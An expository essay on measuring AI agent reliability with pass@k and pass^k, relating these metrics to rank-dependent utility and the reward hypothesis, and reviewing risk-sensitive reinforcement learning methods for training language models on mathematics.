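Pass@1 is the probability that one attempt at a task succeeds, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. Researchers first used pass@k for programming, where automatic tests can identify a working program. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k for work such as customer service, where an agent should handle the same request correctly every time. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. A benchmark reports the average of these figures over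 its tasks.

Two agents can succeed equally often and still differ greatly on both measures.

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same 80% of tasks | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Solves every task 80% of the time | 80% | nearly 100% | 17% |

Either agent has an 80% chance of succeeding at a single randomly chosen task. But someone who can check the result and try again is better off with the second agent, because the first will keep failing the tasks it cannot do, however many times it retries.

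The first agent is better for a job that repeats the same task eight times and is ruined by a single failure. If a company serves eight customers instead, both agents satisfy 80% of them on average, but satisfying seven out of eight counts as a failure under pass^8. The company may still prefer the first agent, because one trial of each task is enough to show which tasks it should leave to its staff. Trials of the second agent can't show which customer will get a bad answer.

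Real agents fall between these extremes. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent based on GPT-5 ten times on each task in OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer work. It succeeded at least once (pass@10) on about 78% of the tasks and all ten times (pass^10) on about 36%. In a set of three runs, its average success rate was about 58%. If every attempt at every task had an independent 58% chance of success, pass@10 would have been almost 100% and pass^10 only 0.4%. A perfectly consistent agent would have scored 58% on both.

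Repeated attempts can also nearly erase the difference between two models. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, compared a Qwen model with a version that had received further training, using tasks from five areas of business. The further training raised the success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) by 4 to 15 percentage points, depending on the area. With five attempts the overall difference was no longer statistically significant, and with 20 it had almost disappeared. The trained version would therefore be much more useful to a company that uses the first answer it gets than to one that can check answers and retry cheaply.

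### Estimating the numbers from a few runs

Suppose an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, the standard estimates are

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k) and pass^k ≈ C(c, k)/C(n, k).

The first is the share of all groups of k observed runs in which at least one run succeeded. The second is the share in which every run succeeded. Both require at least k observed runs (n ≥ k) and are unbiased, meaning they would be right on average if the evaluator repeated the whole exercise many times.

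A single estimate can still be far off. If an agent succeeds in 8 runs out of 10, only one of the 45 possible groups of eight runs contains no failure, so the estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. An agent with a true success rate of 80% has a pass^8 of 0.8⁸, or 16.8%. Ten runs of that agent would give an estimate of zero (seven or fewer successes) about 32% of the time, 2.2% (eight successes) about 30% of the time, 20% (nine successes) about 27% of the time and 100% (ten successes) about 11% of the time. These estimates average 16.8%, but ten runs of one task are too few to tell a fairly reliable agent from a very unreliable one.

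*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which introduced the business tasks that Milletarì and Kundu used, avoids the zeros by raising the observed success rate to the power k. For 8 successes in 10 runs, this gives 16.8% with k = 8. But Milletarì and Kundu show that this method overestimates on average, because lucky sets of runs raise the result by more than unlucky ones lower it. For an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, the estimate from ten runs averages about 29%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) uses simulations to show that the equivalent shortcut for pass@k gives results that are too low on average.

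Evaluators also have to estimate pass^8 for each task separately before averaging. Raising the overall success rate of 80% to the eighth power gives 17% for both agents in the table, although the first agent's pass^8 is 80%. Averaging over many tasks reduces the noise too.

### The worst and the best of several answers

When answers can earn partial credit, the worst score among k answers corresponds to pass^k, and the best score corresponds to pass@k. Rank-dependent theories can represent the average worst score and the average best score exactly.

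In the rank-dependent formula, Pᵢ is the probability that one answer scores at least xᵢ. The worst of k independent answers scores at least xᵢ only if all k of them do, which has probability Pᵢ^k. Expected utility is the same formula with undistorted probabilities, so for the worst of k answers it is

u(x₁) + P₂^k[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + Pₙ^k[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

That is the rank-dependent value of a single answer with the weighting function w(p) = p^k. The best of k answers scores below xᵢ only if all k do, which has probability (1 − Pᵢ)^k. The expected utility of the best answer is therefore the rank-dependent value of a single answer with w(p) = 1 − (1 − p)^k. When the only scores are 0 and 1 and utility equals score, the first value is pass^k and the second is pass@k.

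Model V scores 95 with probability 0.7 and 5 otherwise. The two formulas give these averages:

| Answers from V | Average of the worst | Average of the best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 | 68 |
| 2 | 49.1 | 86.9 |
| 3 | 35.9 | 92.6 |
| 8 | 10.2 | 95.0 |

Model S always scores 60. A user who cares only about average results should therefore choose V when they get one answer or can keep the best of several, and S when they must accept the worst of two or more. With two answers, V's variation lowers the worst score by 18.9 points on average and raises the best by the same amount, which is called V's Gini deviation.

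Keeping the best answer also makes the user's caution matter less. The user who values answers at the square root of their score prefers S when there is only one answer, but considers the better of two answers from V as good as a certain score of 82. The user who squares probabilities values the better of two answers at about 79.5. Both would now choose V, although their attitudes to risk haven't changed.

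### Risk neutrality that looks like a violation

Suppose a firm needs every contract in two languages. A model writes each version separately, and the contract's score is the lower of the two versions' scores. The firm wants the highest average score for its finished contracts. It must choose either the steady or the erratic model from the routine and hard jobs and use it for both versions. Each version has the same chances as a single request did, and the two versions succeed or fail independently.

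In the routine job, contracts from the steady model score 70 and those from the erratic model average 68.9. In the hard job, the steady model averages 0.85 and the erratic model 1.00. The firm therefore prefers the steady model for the routine job and the erratic one for the hard job. An observer who knew only how each model scores on a single answer would see Allais's reversal and conclude that the firm violates independence.

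The firm obeys the independence axiom in its preferences between finished contracts, which is where the axiom matters. If a coin flip decides whether S or V writes the whole contract, the average score is 54.55, halfway between S's 60 and V's 49.1, as independence requires. If a separate flip decides who writes each version, the average drops to 49.0, because good versions are paired with bad ones more often. The chances for any single version are the same in both cases, so an observer who looks only at single versions cannot explain why the firm prefers one flip to two.

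A user who keeps the best answer can instead appear to like mixtures too much. Suppose a third model scores 95 with probability 0.375 and 5 otherwise. The better of two answers from this model averages 59.8, almost the same as S's 60. One answer from each model averages 73.1, because the user can fall back on S's answer when the third model scores 5. Choosing the model for each answer by coin flip averages 66.5, still more than either model alone. Independence forbids preferring a random mixture to both of its parts. The user who checked answers in the earlier example never had such a preference, because they received only one answer and could not replace a bad one with a good one.

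A researcher could tell these kinds of user apart by offering a single answer that the user can neither replace nor combine with another. A risk-neutral user then chooses V, while someone who really squares probabilities still chooses S.

### What it takes to keep the best answer

Asking for several answers helps only if the user can tell which is best. Two answers from V differ in score 42% of the time. If the user picks the better one with probability a when they differ, the average result is 49.1 + 37.8a. A user who always picks the better answer averages 86.9, one who picks it 80% of the time averages 79.3, and one who guesses averages 68, no more than from a single answer. A user who finds confident falsehoods more convincing than careful answers could average less than 68.

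Flaws in a check matter most when the model is rarely right. Suppose a user keeps trying until an answer passes a check that accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. If the model is right 70% of the time, 99.6% of the accepted answers are right. If it is right 1% of the time, only about half are. Further attempts increase the chance that some answer will pass, without making that answer any more likely to be right.

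Expert judgement is one such imperfect check. In February 2026, OpenAI published attempts at the ten mathematics problems in a challenge called First Proof. It initially thought its solution to the second problem was probably correct, but concluded that it was wrong after reading the organisers' commentary and other people's analysis. It still thought at least five of its other solutions were likely to be right.

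For variation to be useful, failed attempts also have to cost little. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calculates cost per success by dividing the cost of all attempts, including recovery from failures and the time people spend on review, by the number of successes. If an attempt costs $5 and succeeds 10% of the time, a success costs $50 on average before review. When agents act on real systems, the damage from a failure may be harder to put a dollar figure on. For example, an agent might book the right flight on its second attempt but leave the customer with a ticket for the wrong flight as well.

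The third requirement is that attempts do not all fail for the same reason. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that when attempts share a hidden condition, the true pass^k is at least as high as the overall success rate raised to the power k. By the same reasoning, pass@k is no higher than the formula for independent attempts gives. Suppose the wording of a request sets V's chance of a brilliant answer at 50% or 90%, with equal probability. The overall chance is still 70%, but the better of two answers now averages 83.3 instead of 86.9, while the worse averages 52.7 instead of 49.1. If both answers were always identical, each average would be 68. Shared weaknesses therefore help a user who has to accept the worst answer, although they made V riskier for a provider adding up results over many users.

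Ambiguous instructions are one such shared condition, because an agent that has misread a request may well misread it again. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues allowed their GPT-5 agent up to five retries without explaining what had gone wrong, its success rate rose from 57.6% to 64.5%. Clearer instructions raised it to 68.1% with no retries, and retries with an explanation of each failure raised it to 73.0%. The comparison somewhat favors clear instructions, because the researchers wrote them with the help of the grading script, which an ordinary user would not have.

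### Four thousand mathematics problems

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, so about 9% led to a published result. An invoice processor with that success rate would be useless, but in mathematics a failed attempt leaves the problem unchanged, and OpenAI could omit it from the release.

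*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI was therefore mostly choosing among problems rather than among many attempts at the same one, so the 9% is not a pass@k figure. If each problem gets one attempt, the expected number of solutions is the sum of the model's chances of solving each problem, and variation does not increase it. A variable model was worth using because OpenAI was free to discard its failures.

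Suppose a correct proof is worth 100, a published flawed proof is worth −50 and a discarded attempt is worth 0. A model that solves 9% of problems and writes a flawed proof for the rest averages −36.5 per problem if every proof is published, and 9 if a perfect check removes the flawed ones. Another model always proves a minor result worth 5. A risk-neutral user would choose this steadier model without the check, and adding the check would be enough to make them switch to the first.

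The attempts were cheap. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates that this costs $100 to $1,000. If the unsuccessful attempts cost as much as the successful ones, the total cost per published result was about 11 times as much, or $1,100 to $11,000.

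About 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. The three failures were therefore not independent. Leech and colleagues count 14 other proofs that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level.

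A Lean proof shows that the statement in the code is true, but readers still have to compare that statement with the theorem in the paper. Xena found that the code did not state the main theorem in about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. In the paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem open since 1960, the main theorem in the code was one of the paper's corollaries.

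Running the check can also take a lot of computing power. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 13 million lines of code. Xena's author ran out of memory trying to compile it and succeeded only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A user who needed that much computing for every check would have to count it as part of the resources each attempt uses, and might do better with a model that needs fewer attempts.

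## Can a reward function express an attitude to risk?

Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning, in which a program takes actions and receives a number, called a reward, for how well it does. The program's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, and its return is the total reward it collects. Standard training aims to find the policy with the highest average return, so it is risk neutral in reward. A developer who wants a cautious model could try to build the caution into the rewards. Whether this works depends on the kind of caution and on whether the model receives its reward all at once or over several steps.

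The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of some reward. If this reward hypothesis is right, then for any reasonable attitude to risk there must be a reward function that expresses it.

### The fifth axiom

Bowling and colleagues worked out what conditions a person's preferences must meet for the hypothesis to hold. They consider preferences over histories, which are records of everything an agent observed and did, and over lotteries between histories. If these preferences satisfy the four axioms of expected utility theory, every history has a utility, and one could define the reward for each step as the utility it adds. But that reward might depend on the whole history, so a program with limited memory might be unable to compute it. Most training uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. Bowling and colleagues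 prove that a Markov reward can represent someone's preferences if and only if they satisfy the four axioms and a fifth, called temporal γ-indifference.

Under the fifth axiom, adding the same step to the beginning of two histories must multiply the difference in value between them by a factor γ from 0 to 1, which may depend on the step but not on the histories. Suppose γ is 1 and a coin flip decides which of two histories an agent will live through. If the step has to be added to the beginning of one of them, the person must not care which, even if they much prefer one history to the other.

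It follows that the past can never reverse a preference about the future. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) makes this a separate axiom, called memorylessness. The paper also drops the continuity axiom to allow for an outcome so bad that no benefit could justify the slightest extra chance of it. Someone with this attitude still obeys the independence axiom, but describing their preferences takes two reward numbers instead of one. They first compare policies by the chance of avoiding the disaster, and consider ordinary reward only to break ties.

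### Does the hypothesis exclude reasonable goals?

Abel and colleagues point out that a goal written as a Markov reward must satisfy all five axioms. One of these is independence, so no such reward can represent the preferences of the firm that wants the steady model for the routine job and the erratic one for the hard job. Abel and colleagues also complain that completeness requires people to compare values such as happiness and justice even if they find them incomparable. They want researchers to know what rewards exclude and to consider other ways of stating goals, but not to abandon rewards.

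Bowling and colleagues address the broader objection that people are often irrational. They reply that experiments show how people behave, and that someone can have a goal that fits the axioms but pursue it badly. This accounts well for people who give up Allais's pattern once they see the case against it, but it does not answer Buchak, who defends such choices as rational. If she is right, then by the theorem developers need something other than a Markov reward to express some reasonable preferences.

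### When the right choice depends on earlier answers

Even someone who obeys independence may be unable to express their caution as a Markov reward. Suppose a user needs two answers and values the pair at the square root of its total score. The first answer has been scored, and the user now chooses between models S and V for the second.

| Score of the first answer | Value if S answers next | Value if V answers next | Choice |
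|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.75 | 7.49 | S |
| 100 | 12.65 | 12.85 | V |

The user switches to V once the first answer scores about 13 points, since a useless second answer then does less damage. A Markov reward for the second answer cannot reproduce this switch, because it gives each model the same average reward whatever the first answer scored. The user's preferences violate the fifth axiom but not independence.

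Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a general version of this result. They assume that each step of delay multiplies a reward by the same discount factor, and that this factor is at least 0.5 (in practice it is usually 0.9 or more). Under this assumption, if two Markov rewards rank all possible sequences of events in the same order, one return must equal the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus a constant. The square root of a return ranks sequences in the same order as the return but is not related to it in this way, so it cannot be the return of any Markov reward. The same argument excludes logarithmic, quadratic and exponential utilities.

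The theorem requires the new reward to rank all policies correctly. If the reward only had to score the best policy highest, some Markov reward would work whenever that policy always takes the same action in the same situation. Skalse and Abate choose the stricter requirement because training on complex tasks seldom finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly.

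The user can solve the problem by including the running total in the situation the agent observes. The reward for each answer is then the amount it adds to the square root of the total. A second answer scoring 95 earns 9.75 if the first scored 0, but only 3.96 if the first scored 100. Lepel and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, show that an agent needs no other information about the past if its goal depends only on the distribution of its total reward. But including the total gives the agent many more situations to learn about, and Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, note that the resulting algorithms need much more computation.

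Adding the total does not help with every risk-sensitive goal. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that randomly receives a reward of 0 or 1 and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. It aims to maximize its average total minus a penalty for variance. If both first rewards are equally likely and the penalty is more than 2 per unit of variance, the agent does best to choose the opposite of its first reward, so that the total is always 1. Bowling and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the fifth axiom and say that giving the agent more information about the past overcomes it.

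However, this goal also violates independence. It ranks a guaranteed total of 2 above a guaranteed total of 1. Mixing each of these equally with a guaranteed 1 reverses the order, because an even chance of 2 or 1 has a variance of 0.25, and the penalty for that variance outweighs the higher average. If the first reward is recorded, a reward function could make the agent's best policy optimal, but no reward function could reproduce the whole ranking.

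### One answer with one grade

A developer who trains a model on single answers can avoid the problem of earlier rewards. The model writes many tokens, but the grader scores only the finished answer, so the return is that score. The developer can instead use any utility function of the score as the reward. If an answer scoring x gets a reward of √x, a user with square-root utility prefers the policy with the highest average reward.

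Skalse and Abate recognise exceptions like this in tree-shaped environments, where each situation can arise in only one way. They give these exceptions little weight because the designer would need to know the environment in detail, and the resulting reward would not work in other environments. For a single graded answer, the designer only needs to know that no other reward comes before or after the grade. The difficulty remains when an agent earns points for each part of a long task, or when a user cares about the total from several answers.

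### Rewards for rank-dependent goals

Replacing the score with a utility does not work for the user who squares probabilities, even for a single answer. This user would rather have either model, S or V, than a coin flip between them. If each score had a fixed reward, the coin flip's average reward would be halfway between the two models' averages, but this preference requires it to be lower than both.

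The obstacle is that an answer's weight depends on where it ranks among the policy's other answers. Suppose a model scores 95 with probability p and 5 otherwise, and this user values it at 5 + 90p². A small increase in p then adds value at a rate of 180p points per unit of probability, which is 126 when p is 0.7 and 54 when p is 0.3. To train on this user's preferences, the developer would have to set the gap between the rewards for a 95 and a 5 to 126 in the first case and 54 in the second. As the model improved, the developer would have to keep recalculating the reward for the same answer. Lepel and Barakat derive a training rule that makes this kind of correction using the distribution of returns under the current policy.

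Another difficulty is that the best policy for people who overweight small chances may be random. Suppose someone with the weighting function √p chooses between 60 for sure and a 36% chance of 100, with 0 otherwise. Each option is worth 60 to them, but a coin flip between the two is worth about 66. Under a Markov reward, at least one of the best policies never randomises, so the coin flip cannot be better than both options.

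Some training methods add an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping the choice of actions random, which can make a mixture of two actions better than either. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies independence only to randomness in the environment, not to the policy's own. Under this restriction, entropy bonuses follow from the axioms instead of violating them. The restriction offers little to someone choosing between S and V, though. Much of the variation between a language model's answers comes from sampling tokens, which is the policy's own randomness, but a useless answer is just as useless whatever the source of the randomness.

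Developers can also state goals without ordinary rewards, for example with logical formulas or several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 methods and argues that none can express the widest range of goals and is also easy to optimise.

### Exponential utility

One curved utility avoids the problem of earlier rewards. Exponential utility gives a model the value

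(1/b) log E[exp(b r)],

where r is the score divided by 100, E is the average over possible answers and log is the natural logarithm. The number b sets the attitude to risk. Negative values express caution and positive values boldness, and the result approaches the ordinary average as b approaches 0. Multiplied by 100 to return to the original scale, the values for V are:

| b | Value of V | Choice between V and S |
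|---|---|---|
| −5 | 29 | S |
| −1 | 59 | S |
| near 0 | 68 | V |
| 1 | 75 | V |
| 5 | 88 | V |

Under exponential utility, adding a fixed amount to every possible score raises the value by that amount, so points already earned never change the choice. Marthe and colleagues prove that this makes exponential utility special for dynamic programming, a method that finds the best action at the last step and works backwards. The method compares actions without using the reward earned so far, and it chooses the best action in each situation regardless of what might have happened in others. Ignoring other situations requires independence, which leads to expected utility. Ignoring past reward then leaves only exponential utility and the plain average, if the goal varies continuously with the distribution of returns and later rewards count in full. Alaoui and Penta reached the same two forms of utility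 when they separated pure risk aversion from diminishing value.

*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) shows that a more general form of dynamic programming can optimise any expected utility if the number of steps is finite and there is no discounting. This is compatible with the result of Marthe and colleagues, because this form keeps track of the reward so far.

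Skalse and Abate's theorem excludes exponential utility only because it fixes the discount factor γ, which Bowling and colleagues let vary between steps. With b = −1, a developer can reward a score of x with 1 − e^(−x/100) and multiply all later rewards by e^(−x/100). Two answers that each score 60 then earn 0.451 + 0.549 × 0.451, or 0.699, which is exactly the exponential utility of a total score of 120. This form of pure risk aversion therefore satisfies all five axioms.

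Ordinary discounting makes exponential utility harder to use. Suppose b is −5 and each step of delay reduces a reward by 10%. An answer 17 steps away counts for 17% of its score, so the agent judges its risk as if b were about −0.8 and plans to use V. If the agent restarts the calculation when that step arrives, it will prefer S. To keep to the original plan, it has to use a different b at each step. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026), research on the discounted case is still relatively limited.

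### Judging risk once or at every step

For most other attitudes to risk, a developer also has to decide whether to apply them to the whole return or at each step. A whole-return, or static, measure evaluates the distribution of the final total. A stepwise, or nested, measure works backward from the last step, replacing the possible outcomes at each step with a single cautious value.

The difference grows with the number of steps. Suppose a user adds up the scores of several independent answers and judges risk by CVaR, the average over the worst tenth of outcomes.

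| Number of answers | Total from S | V, judged on the whole total | V, judged at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 600 | 446 | 50 |
| 100 | 6,000 | about 6,070 | 500 |

On the whole-return measure, V's good and bad answers partly cancel out, and V overtakes S by the hundredth answer. The stepwise measure treats every answer as useless, although the chance of even ten useless answers in a row is only 6 in a million. Rojas and Lee (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Measures*, consider whole-return measures easier to interpret. A user can understand "the average of the worst tenth of totals", but the stepwise figure of 500 does not describe any tenth of V's totals.

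A stepwise measure has the advantage of keeping an agent's choices consistent over time. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives an example of the inconsistency it avoids. An agent has a 90% chance of ending with 2 and a 10% chance of facing a further choice, between 0 for certain and a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. At the start, the worst tenth of outcomes averages 0.7 if the agent plans to gamble and 0 if it does not, so it plans to gamble. But if it reaches the choice and considers the worst tenth of the outcomes that remain, the gamble is worth −2, so it abandons the plan, as the firm did when it learned that its request was one of the 11.

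The agent can stick to its plan by changing the fraction of outcomes it averages over. Every outcome that can follow the choice is in the worst tenth as seen from the start, so the agent should now average over all of them, which again gives 0.7 for the gamble. It therefore has to remember how it reached the choice. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) explains that the best policy under a stepwise measure never needs this memory.

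The stepwise measure, though convenient, can make an agent extremely cautious. Gagne and Dayan extend their example with a remote outcome of −5, which would occur about once in 10,000 attempts. At each step back from the end, the stepwise measure keeps only the worst tenth of the possibilities, and the −5 fills that tenth every time, so the agent prefers a certain loss of 4 at the start. The added outcome hardly changes the whole-return measure.

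Without discounting, exponential utility gives the same answer whether the developer applies it once or at every step, so it is consistent and easy to interpret. But the caution it implies does not decrease as good answers accumulate, as with the provider that still chose S for a million users.

The choice of measure matters for a single answer too if each token counts as a step. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (2025) applies stepwise measures to training language models on human preferences, and describes these measures as the more conservative kind. In an answer hundreds of tokens long, a small chance of a bad continuation at each token could lower the value far more under a stepwise measure than under one applied only to the finished answer.

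## What happens when language models are trained on risk-sensitive objectives?

The effect of risk-sensitive training depends on what counts as the risk. In mathematics, where answers are right or wrong, researchers have reported gains from one method they call risk-seeking and another they call risk-averse, because both give more weight to hard problems. With open-ended answers, risk-averse training has made the worst answers less harmful, but the evidence is mixed on whether it lowers average quality.

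### Rewarding unusually good answers

Models often learn mathematics through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program gives each final answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In a common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes a group of answers to the same problem. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, and many versions also divide this difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely.

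Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, replaced the average reward on each problem with the exponential utility from the previous section, using positive values of b, which express boldness. In their method, RS-GRPO, an answer with reward r has the advantage

(1/b)[exp(br)/M − 1],

where M is the average of exp(br) over the group. As b approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary advantage.

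The change can help a model that usually gives a mediocre answer. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of giving a mediocre answer worth 0.6, a 9% chance of giving a worthless one and a 1% chance of giving a perfect one worth 1. Its average reward is 0.55, so the perfect answer has an advantage of 0.45 and the mediocre one only 0.05. But the simplest kind of training reinforces each answer in proportion to its advantage multiplied by its probability. It therefore reinforces the mediocre answer ten times as strongly as the perfect one, and since the probabilities have to add up to 1, the perfect answer becomes less likely. When b is 8, the mediocre answer's advantage is slightly negative and the perfect answer's is about 2.6, so the perfect answer becomes more likely.

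Jiang and colleagues prove that an ordinary update can make the best action less likely in this way, and that a large enough b always makes it more likely. In their demonstration with 100 possible actions, each with a fixed reward, the best action earned 1.0, but the policy started concentrated around one that earned 0.6. Neither ordinary training nor training with b below 4 got past 0.6, while training with higher values of b reached 1.0. But increasing b eventually slows learning, because each update then improves the policy by less.

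### Why bold training favours hard problems

On a single right-or-wrong problem, b cannot change which policy is best, because every risk attitude prefers the higher success rate. But one model has to learn many problems at once, and b affects how much an improvement on each of them counts. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the objective values its performance on that problem at

(1/b) log[1 + p(e^b − 1)].

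When b is positive, this function is concave in p, so each extra percentage point of success is worth less than the one before. The advantages for a group of 16 answers show the effect:

| Right answers out of 16 | Ordinary advantage, right and wrong answers | Advantage with b = 2, right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 and −0.06 | 2.14 and −0.14 |
| 8 | 0.50 and −0.50 | 0.38 and −0.38 |
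| 15 | 0.06 and −0.94 | 0.03 and −0.43 |

In ordinary training, the gap between right and wrong answers is always 1. With b = 2, the gap is 2.28 on the hard problem and 0.46 on the easy one, so an extra percentage point of success counts five times as much on the hard problem. The objective is risk-seeking over the answers to a single problem, but it is higher when success is spread evenly across problems. A 50% success rate on each of two problems scores 0.717 on average, while solving one every time and the other never scores 0.5.

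This preference also means that, over a set of problems, the objective is not an expected utility. Suppose one policy always solves the first of two problems and never the second, while another does the reverse. Each policy scores 0.5, but flipping a coin before each answer to choose between them scores 0.717. Preferring a mixture to both of its parts violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory. But a risk-neutral user who keeps the best of several answers would want the same mixture, so training a model this way doesn't necessarily reflect an unusual attitude to risk.

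In the main experiments, Jiang and colleagues set b to 2 and tested models on six sets of mathematics problems. The table lists three of these models, with the average percentage of problems each solved on one attempt (pass@1) and in at least one of 32 attempts (pass@32).

| Model | Before training | GRPO | RS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 6.7 and 30.5 | 21.4 and 37.5 | 21.3 and 42.0 |
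| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4.9 and 28.7 | 26.6 and 45.3 | 28.6 and 48.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 14.8 and 38.4 | 27.7 and 48.1 | 30.3 and 53.1 |

The gains came mostly from hard problems, as the formula predicts. When the researchers compared 1,024 answers per problem from the two trained versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 8% of problems had no right answers under GRPO but a success rate of up to 40% under RS-GRPO, while 3% showed the reverse. RS-GRPO was less reliable on some easy problems, with 3% of problems going from always right under GRPO to sometimes wrong under RS-GRPO, and 1% going from sometimes wrong to always right.

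On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a method designed to maximise pass@k had a higher pass@32 than RS-GRPO, at 51.0, but its pass@1 was 26.2, slightly below GRPO's. Jiang and colleagues attribute the lower pass@1 to such methods ignoring problems that the model already solves fairly often, whereas RS-GRPO continues to learn from them.

### The same effect under the opposite label

In *RiskPO*, Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025) describe their method as risk-averse and report similar benefits. RiskPO groups problems into bundles, usually of five, and scores each bundle by the number of right answers. It gives extra weight to bundles with scores in the lowest fifth and ignores further improvement in the highest fifth. It updates the thresholds for these groups during training.

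Suppose the lower threshold is 1, the upper threshold is 4 and the lowest bundles get double weight. Raising a bundle's score from 0 to 1 is then worth 2, from 2 to 3 is worth 1, and from 4 to 5 is worth nothing. The value of a bundle is concave in its score, just as the value of a problem under RS-GRPO is concave in its success rate. Since low-scoring bundles mostly contain hard problems, both methods shift effort towards them. The two labels differ because RS-GRPO's refers to variation among answers to the same problem, while RiskPO's refers to variation in the total score across several problems.

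The experiments with RiskPO support this explanation. When Ren and colleagues reversed the weights to favour the highest bundles, the model improved faster than the cautious version for the first 50 steps but then fell behind. Its pass@1 on MATH rose from 52% to 54%, while the cautious version reached 56%. The reversed weights favour easy problems, so this result does not count against RS-GRPO. A negative b in RS-GRPO would also favour easy problems. With b = −2, an extra percentage point of success counts five times as much on the easy problem in the table as on the hard one.

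RiskPO's advantage over GRPO also depended on bundling. With one problem per bundle, RiskPO averaged 65.8% on two easier benchmarks, below GRPO's 66.6%, but with five it averaged 68.3%. The researchers say that the thresholds become unstable when bundles are too small. Another likely reason is that a single right-or-wrong reward can't distinguish among the worst answers. If a model fails a problem more than a fifth of the time, the worst fifth of its answers are all wrong and receive the same reward.

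On six harder benchmarks, RiskPO's average pass@1 was 46.7%, compared with 40.4% for GRPO and 43.9% for DAPO, the best of the other methods tested. This comparison is less precise than it looks because some of the benchmarks are very small. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics competition, RiskPO scored 33.3% and DAPO 26.6%, a difference of two problems. Ren and colleagues tracked RiskPO's lead over GRPO during training on two benchmarks, and on both it grew with the number of attempts per problem.

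The two papers also appear to disagree about whether bold training makes a model's answers less varied. Ren and colleagues argue that it does, and their reversed version quickly lost variety. But Jiang and colleagues found the least variety at b = 0, the risk-neutral setting. Both findings make sense if variety depends on whether training favours easy or hard problems.

### Does a gain on the first attempt have a price?

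Ordinary reinforcement learning often improves a model's first attempt but makes the model less useful to someone who can try many times. In the RS-GRPO experiments, GRPO raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's pass@1 from 9.9% to 11.8% but lowered its pass@32 from 27.9% to 21.0%.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) proves that a trade-off of this kind is unavoidable in a simplified model of training. In this setup, a language model has a fixed set of strategies, each with some chance of solving each problem, and picks one at random for every attempt. Training makes strategies with a high average success rate more likely, so others become less likely.

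Suppose one strategy always solves eight out of ten problems and never the other two, while a second strategy does the reverse. A model that uses the first strategy 60% of the time has a pass@1 of 56%. Training that raises this share to 90% increases pass@1 to 74%. But the model now tries the second strategy only 10% of the time, so its pass@10 falls from 99.9% to 93.0%.

If each strategy can solve some problems that no other strategy can, any change that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on at least one problem. For the original model to overtake the trained one after enough attempts, the hardest problems must also be solvable only by strategies whose average success rate is below the original pass@1. The example meets both conditions. If only the first holds, the trained model still does worse on some problem, but that may not be one of the hardest, and the trained model can stay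 ahead however many attempts the user makes.

It is not enough for each strategy to be the best at something. In Liu's example, each of three strategies is the best at one of three problems. The third strategy always solves its own problem and solves the other two 96% of the time, nearly as often as the two strategies that specialize in them. Replacing a 60–40 mix of those specialists with the third strategy keeps the success rate at 96% on the first problem and raises it from 94% to 96% on the second and from 50% to 100% on the third.

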